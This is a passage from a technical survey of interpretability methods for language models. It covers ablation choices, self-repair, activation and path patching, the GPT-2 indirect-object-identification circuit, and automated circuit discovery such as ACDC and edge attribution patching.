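### What to put in the component's place

Replacing a component's output can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes whatever the component conveyed about the input, and spoofing inserts something false or unfamiliar. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, and later components treat these as two different signals. Setting the output to 0 sends the first signal for every input. Setting it to its mean, 5, gives later components a value they never received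 in training. Replacing it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input sends the wrong signal for half the inputs.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Zero and mean ablation also insert constants, so their loss cannot be lower. Neither can the average loss under resample ablation, which inserts random values independent of the input. Optimal ablation therefore always gives the smallest effect of the four, and any excess in the other three must come from spoofing.

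The comparison covers every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. The last column of the table gives each method's rank correlation with a method designed for this task, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Question it answers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | How does the model do if the component writes nothing? | 0.590 |
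| Mean | the component's average output | How much does the variation in its output matter? | 0.825 |
| Resample | its output on a random other input | How much does it matter that the output belongs to this input? | 0.828 |
| Optimal | the constant with the lowest loss | How well can the model do if the component conveys nothing about the input? | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resample ablation and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. So most of the effect that the older methods measured on this task was probably spoofing. The correlations are weaker evidence, because the name-swapping method is itself a form of ablation and its results aren't known to be correct.

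Mean and optimal ablation can also mislead, because they miss contributions that stay constant across a task. If a head contributes the same signal on every sentence, such as "the next word is a name", the constant that replaces its output preserves that signal, and the head seems unimportant for it. Zero ablation would reveal the contribution.

The choice between zeros and means sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics problems. Replacing their outputs with zeros cut the score on those problems by about 41%, and using means cut it by about 36%, a difference well within the variation between runs. General ability fell by 1% either way. Removing five random heads cut the mathematics score by about 6%.

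### Heads that matter only together

Researchers began removing attention heads soon after transformers came into use. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the translations improved. But when they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, performance held up only until about 20% were gone in the translation model and about 40% in BERT, an early Google language model, then fell sharply.

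In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score out of 100. Heads with a recognisable role, such as attending to the neighbouring word, were removed last. However, they kept training the encoder as they pruned it, so the ten remaining heads may have learned to do work that other heads did before. The result shows how few heads are enough for the task, but not how many the original model used.

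Removing components one at a time can understate their combined effect. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four first-layer heads together lowered a model's accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151. Removing each head alone lowered it by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, which adds up to about half the joint drop.

The simplest case is a component that computes

$$C = \max(A, B)$$

with A and B both equal to 1. Setting A to zero leaves C at 1, and so does setting B to zero. Setting both to zero takes C from 1 to 0. A causal map built from single ablations would give both edges a score of zero, although C gets its whole value from A and B. The opposite error happens when $C = A \times B$. Removing either one now takes C from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2 when there was only 1 to lose.

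### Self-repair

Removing A from $\max(A, B)$ doesn't change B's output, but in a language model, later components often change their output when an earlier one is removed, and make up for part of the loss. Wang and colleagues found this self-repair in the IOI circuit. When they removed the name-mover heads, other heads that did not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three main name movers lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the direct contribution of eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

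McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the answer, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

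Two changes in later layers accounted for the gap. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, as an earlier guess had suggested it might.

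Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

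Part of this repair involves no other component at all. The final layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to some $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with nothing after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

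where DE is the direct effect. Take a token with a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 of it, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. In the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they describe as a rough guide.

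Another part of the repair comes from a few neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. These neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

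Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that the neurons that work against the head are the model for it: what looks like a response to damage is an opposition that was there all along. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set those neurons to a series of values. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the neuron's normal value, $\lambda = -1$ its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 the midpoint. If a later component switched on only in an emergency, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. In 68 of the 81 later components they tested, it followed a straight line,

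$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

and in 52 of the 68 the slope $\gamma$ was negative, so the component supported the verdict more as the main neurons supported it less.

Zero ablation can reverse or strengthen a neuron's signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. On the same scale, setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -2$ for a true statement, which is past the value for "false", and to $\lambda = 2$ for a false statement, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal.

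The straight lines are good evidence against an emergency switch on this task, but weaker evidence that a single explanation covers all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components because those components promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Outside this task they tested only IOI, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the line. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, compared with the earlier 30%. This may be because swapping one realistic value for another does not shorten the stream as removal does.

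### Does self-repair grow with the model?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models on IOI and found that larger models repaired less of the damage. The paper splits the repair into rescaling, changes in other heads and MLPs, and changes in copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. For heads that contributed 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered slightly more than the full loss, while Pythia-12B still lost 0.38. Much of the difference comes from the copy-suppression heads. They normally subtract 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so weakening their suppression can restore less in the large model.

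They also ran a version in which they held the most responsive later heads, including the copy-suppression heads, at their normal outputs. All figures in the table are in logits, and a negative fall means a rise.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in the right name's lead | Fall with those heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
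| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

Holding the heads fixed increased the damage at every size, so the larger models still have protective responses. Gupta and colleagues suspect that other changes cancel more of the benefit of these responses, but have not tested this. The trend may also be specific to IOI. When Wang removed the five main induction heads, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large lost under 5% of their gain from induction, though perhaps only because these models have many other induction heads.

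### Removing several components at once

Removing A and B together solves the problem with $\max(A, B)$, but only if one knows which components to combine. Testing every pair of heads is feasible in GPT-2 small, but if three components can each do the job alone, removing any two of them causes no damage. The model has 487,344 triples of heads, and the total number of possible sets, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, is too large to test exhaustively.

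Gong and colleagues avoid the search by starting from a set $S$ that the researcher already knows to be important. For every other head $u$, they measure the effect of ablating it with $S$ present and again with $S$ removed:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

In the example, B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is removed, so its score is 1. A component unrelated to C scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that if a backup is completely inactive until needed, no measurement of single components in the intact model can reliably distinguish it from an unrelated component. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and GPT-2 small needs fewer than 300.

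With the three name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the 94% to 40%, so the method's results depend on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of heads, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to find A first.

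### Early layers and the choice of metric

Removing a component from the first layers changes the input to nearly everything after it, so a large effect may have little to do with the behaviour under study. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), zeroing any one of the four first-layer heads of a small trained model raised the loss by more than 3 nats. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also measures general performance, which helps distinguish damage to the behaviour under study from damage to the whole model. Removing all 16 first-layer heads lowered accuracy on the test task to 0.129, about as low as removing the four chosen heads did. But it raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96, while removing the four chosen heads raised it only to 1.82.

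Huang had the same problem on the copying task. Four of the five heads with the largest effects were in the first two layers, where one would not expect induction heads. These heads had far larger effects than random heads, and their ranking was nearly the same on new examples. But when Huang compared their effects on copying and arithmetic, the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads, and it shrank in a bigger run.

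Different metrics can give different results for the same ablation. GPT-2 small answered 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on copying, where removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing a single answer. The log-probability of the right answer changed in both cases. The usual metric for IOI is the difference between the two names' logits. If a head raises both logits by the same amount, removing it leaves the difference unchanged, even if the model then gives "the" a higher probability than either name.

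### What follows from a large effect or from none

A large effect shows that, on these inputs, the output depended on the component providing something other than the replacement value. That justifies putting the component on a causal map, but it doesn't show what the component computes. Showing that the component is specific to the behaviour also requires a comparison between tasks, like Huang's.

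If ablation has no effect, the rest of the model can produce the behaviour without the component. That is useful for shrinking the model, but it is weak evidence that the component was not contributing. In Pythia-410M, removing heads that contributed 0.8 logits slightly increased the correct name's lead. A null result is more convincing if the component also has a small direct effect, and if ablating it still does nothing after other important components have been removed. A null result in one model also may not hold in a larger one. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of the name-copying heads at low precision, as developers do to save memory, 55% of those heads' lost contribution reached the output in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B.

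## Swapping activations between prompts

Ablating a component removes everything it conveys about the input. For a model completing "The Colosseum is in", that could include the landmark, the language of the sentence and that a place name should come next. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the component's activations with those from a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of second prompt determines which components patching locates. Activations from "The Louvre is in" locate the components that deal with the landmark, while activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locate those that deal with the language.

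### Three runs and a score

The standard experiment, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the altered prompt.
3. In the patched run, it processes the altered prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved clean one.

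The score is the share of the lost behaviour that the patch restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that records and edits activations, provides example values for GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary". The metric is Mary's logit minus John's, which is 3.337 on the clean prompt and −3.202 on the corrupted one. If restoring one head's clean output raised the corrupted value to 0.72, the effect would be (0.72 + 3.202)/(3.337 + 3.202), or 0.60. A patch that leaves the metric unchanged scores 0, and one that lowers it further scores below 0.

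The tutorial applies this to the residual stream at every layer and position, averaging over eight prompts. Only the second name differs between the prompts, so restoring the stream there before the first layer recreates the clean run and must score 1. That position continues to matter until layers 7 and 8, where heads move the information to the final position. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, warns against reading too much into such a map. It shows where the model carries the identity of the second name, but not where it works out that the name is a repeat. A model that copied the second name to the end and compared the names there would produce the same picture. (Each patch needs its own run, so for large models researchers often estimate the effects from gradients.)

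### Noising and denoising

Putting clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is denoising. It tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising is the reverse: corrupted activations go into a clean run, to test whether the component is necessary. The two can disagree completely. Let A and B both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and patch A alone:

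| Circuit | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | C stays 0 | C falls to 0 |
| C = A or B | C rises to 1 | C stays 1 |

Noising therefore misses the same redundant components as ablation, and denoising misses components that work only in combination. Running both covers these two cases but can still miss components when redundancy and combination are mixed. For example, if C = (A and B) or (D and E), no single patch in either direction changes C.

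Heimersheim and Nanda give an example closer to a transformer. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that responds to the combination. Noising identifies the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit and can miss all the earlier steps.

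The component is also sufficient only given everything the two prompts share. In the Mary and John example, the corrupted prompt still supplies both names and a sentence that one of them would complete. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a patch that changes the output does not show that the component is necessary, or that it is the only one that would have worked.

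### From components to edges

Patching a head changes the input to everything after it, so the effect doesn't show which later component used the head's output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of IOI, changes the head's contribution to the input of only one later component. To score the edge from a sender to a receiver, they ran the model four times. In the first two runs, they saved the activations on an original and an altered prompt. In the third, they ran the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the altered one and every other head held at its original output. They recorded the receiver's input from this run. In the fourth, they ran the original prompt again, replaced only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let the model compute everything after the receiver normally.

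Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route that passes through them. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs respond, so an "edge" in their map can run through MLPs. The method can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's output as input and adjusts the result.

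### How Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. Their altered prompts kept the original grammar but replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They patched each head's direct path to the logits. Patching three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) sharply lowered the right name's lead, and patching two others (10.7 and 11.10) raised it. The first three heads gave an average of 0.59 of their attention to the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names through the heads' OV matrices. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

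They next looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four inhibition heads. Corrupting the path from these heads to the queries moved the name movers' attention towards the repeated name. They then traced the inhibition heads' values back to duplicate-token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys back to previous-token heads. The eight backup name movers from their ablation experiment complete the circuit.

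| Class | Heads | Role in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | send the same signal, using the mark left by the previous-token heads |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | take the signal to the last position and steer name movers away from "John" |
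| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | eight heads in layers 9–11 | do more of the copying when the name movers are missing |

The induction heads were a surprise because their output here points to the earlier name instead of predicting the next word. Wang and colleagues could only guess that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

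To find out what the four inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues patched them with outputs from sentences that reversed the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both. The right name's lead fell from its normal 3.55 to −0.99 when they reversed the position, to 1.77 when they reversed the identity, and to −3.16 when they reversed both. By symmetry, sentences with the two names' roles exchanged should average a lead of about −3.55, so the four heads carry about 95% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

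### Testing the circuit

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. With the other heads' outputs set to their averages, the 26 heads kept 87% of the correct name's lead over the wrong one. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came at least as close to the full model, so this test could not show that the larger circuit was complete.

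Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared how well each still did the task. The results stayed close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09 logits, almost as large as the original lead of 3.56. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

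The circuit was more useful for predicting an error. If the model depends on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the model preferred it 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

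The 87% figure compares averages, so sentences on which the circuit does too well can cancel out others on which it does badly. Later work suggests that this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. It also cites 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into families. However, a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues found consistent IOI circuits across Pythia models of different sizes. The 26 heads are probably best understood as a summary over many sentences, which may not describe any single sentence exactly.

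### How the corrupted prompt and the metric change the map

Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the main IOI heads by patching one head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They corrupted the second "John" either by swapping in the other name or by adding random noise to its embedding.

| Corruption | Metric | Name-mover (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | Inhibition (of 4) | Negative (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
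|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap | probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Every version missed most of the name movers, but almost every version found all three when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Changing a name's second mention mainly reveals how the model tracks which name is repeated, while changing the first two names reveals where it handles the names themselves. So a head may be missing from a map because it doesn't respond to the difference between the two prompts used to make that map.

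Noise also produces embeddings that the model never received in training. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names exchanged their roles, but noise left attention divided, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the inhibition heads' values then recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, though they don't call results from noise illusory.

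Probability is a poor metric for finding components that hurt performance. After a swap, the original answer's average probability was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The detection cut-off was a drop of 0.027. Patching negative name mover 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022, too little to be detected, although its effect is clear in the logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when patching is scored by logit difference, a patch that merely breaks the model can look like a partial recovery, because the corrupted model gives the wrong name a much higher logit than the right one. In the Mary and John example, a patch that gave both names the same logit would score 3.202/6.539, or 0.49, without restoring any information about the answer. Looking at each name's logit separately would expose this.

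### Can a patch activate a dormant pathway?

Heads and layers are coarse nodes, so researchers also patch single directions within them. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are a component's activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Researchers often choose $v$ by using gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction the model does not use.

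Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on both prompts, although changing it would affect later layers. Swapping the whole activation from A into B therefore leaves the output unchanged. If we instead patch only along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, where the two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$, we add (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and get (0, 1). The patch has turned a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, so the output changes.

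MLP layers have many directions along which this can happen. In each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to 768 coordinates of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what the layer writes. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer that contributes little to IOI. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites figures from their study showing that patching along this direction cut the right name's lead by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think this unlikely because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

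*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the test for such illusions, which removes the part of $v$ that has no effect on the next layer and checks whether the patch still works. The reply applies the test to a toy network from the original paper, with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. Because $h_2$ is 0, the output comes from $h_3$. Patching $h_3$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction of $h_3$ overlaps with directions that have no effect on the output, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that overlap removed, the patch gives an output of only 1.8, so the test rejects a direction that both sides accept.

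Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP directions switched the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Where such effects do occur, they would call them discoveries about how a network represents information, not illusions.

The toy network shows that overlap with ignored directions is no reason to reject a direction. It supports the MLP direction in GPT-2 less, because patching the whole layer, which inserts only values the layer really produces, did not have the same effect. A dormant direction is a real channel in the weights, so it belongs on a structural map, but it belongs on a causal map of IOI only if the model uses it on IOI sentences. Looking for unnaturally large activations would not show whether it does, because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* notes, the change made along one direction is never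 larger than the natural difference between the two activations.

Makelov and colleagues accept patching directions in some cases. They found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the position of the names in IOI, and confirmed its role with experiments that measured more than the final output.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues used a form of denoising, causal tracing, to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restored the clean activations of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Recovery was strongest in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They then changed individual facts by adding a rank-one matrix (the product of one column and one row) to an MLP's weights. The success of these edits seemed to support the idea that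 the facts were stored in those layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on the formula for patching a direction. If $W$ is the matrix with which the MLP writes to the stream, the patch changes the layer's output by $(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,Wv$. An edit that replaces $W$ with $W + ak^T$ changes it by $(k \cdot h_B)\,a$. Setting $a = Wv$ and choosing $k$ so that $k \cdot h_B$ equals $v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B$ makes the two changes identical on that prompt. So whenever patching a direction changes the answer, some edit does the same, even if the patch works through a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

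The location also depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping one subject for another did not. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak, making it 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. After a swap, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

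Tracing might still help with editing in other ways, for instance by making edits more consistent. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which editing one fact often failed to change other facts that logically depend on it. Testing only whether the model gives the new answer would not reveal that failure.

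## Automated circuit search and attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, using the result of each patching experiment to choose the next. Patching every edge would remove the guesswork, but there are many edges. If GPT-2 small's nodes are its 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, embedding and output, and each head's queries, keys and values are separate inputs, then each input of a head in layer $l$ has $1 + 13l$ incoming edges, one from the embedding and 13 from each earlier layer.

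| Edges into | Number |
|---|---|
| Heads' queries, keys and values | 31,320 |
| MLP layers | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 |

Patching one edge on one prompt takes one forward pass, so patching every edge on 100 prompts takes about 3.2 million passes. Llama-3.1-8B has about 806,000 edges by the same count, and each pass takes far more compute.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated circuit search with an algorithm named ACDC (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). It takes a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold $\tau$.

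1. Start with the full graph, and save every component's output on the corrupted prompts.
2. Visit the nodes in reverse order, from the output back to the first layer.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one and replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value. Edges removed earlier stay at their corrupted values.
4. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the divergence rose by less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
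5. Return the edges that remain.

Every edge that ACDC keeps has therefore passed a measured intervention, but the measurement depends on which edges ACDC had already removed. In the earlier example of $C = \max(A, B)$, scoring each edge separately discards both, whereas ACDC removes whichever edge it tries first and then has to keep the other, so the choice between A and B reflects only the search order. Conmy and colleagues found one task where the order changed the result, and Makou and colleagues found that repeated runs return different circuits that work about equally well.

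On one test task, continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On indirect object identification (IOI), every head in the circuit that Conmy and colleagues display was also in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Both comparisons assume that the circuits found by hand are correct. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built to run known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC did poorly on both when it patched in corrupted activations, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros.

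### Estimating every edge from gradients

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. A single backward pass, the same operation that training uses, gives the gradient of the metric $m$ with respect to every activation in the model. If a component's activation is $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, the first-order estimate of the effect of patching is

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

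For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the change in $u$'s output multiplies the gradient at $v$'s input:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u' - u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{input}(v)}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the graph, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) turned this into edge attribution patching (EAP), which ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top $k$. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) chooses $k$ with a binary search for the smallest circuit that reaches a target score, which takes about 15 tests for 32,491 edges.

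EAP can't use ACDC's metric, the KL divergence from the clean model. That divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradients there are zero and every edge would score zero. Researchers use a metric such as the logit difference instead.

The same problem affects single components whose effect has levelled off. Suppose $m = \min(1, a)$, with $a = 3$ on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, but the function is flat at $a = 3$, so the gradient and the estimated change are both zero. Similarly, an attention head that puts 99% of its attention on one token hardly responds to a small change in its query, although a large change could redirect its attention completely.

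Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient at $n$ points between the corrupted and the clean value:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{k}{n}(a - a')}$$

With five points in the example, $a$ takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the lowest value and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. Ten points give −0.9, and the estimate approaches −1 as the number of points grows.

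EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) has two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the clean and corrupted token embeddings in $n$ proportions and reruns the model on each blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that EAP-IG-inputs is inexact because it weights every gradient equally, even though most of a component's change may occur over one part of the range of proportions. The exact calculation multiplies each gradient by the component's change from one blend to the next.

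EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of patching each edge without actually patching it. They also score each edge on its own, so even perfect estimates would miss redundant edges. Researchers can check the highest-scoring edges by patching them.

### Training a mask over the edges

Another approach is to learn which edges to keep. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, describe the general method. Each edge gets a mask value $z_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the clean signal gets through. In its simplest form, the input to $v$ becomes

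$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_u \left[z_{uv}\, u + (1 - z_{uv})\, u'\right]$$

The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the mask to minimise

$$D_{KL}(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum z_{uv}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping an edge. Afterwards, researchers round each value to 0 or 1. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, works in this way, as does Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling (UGS).

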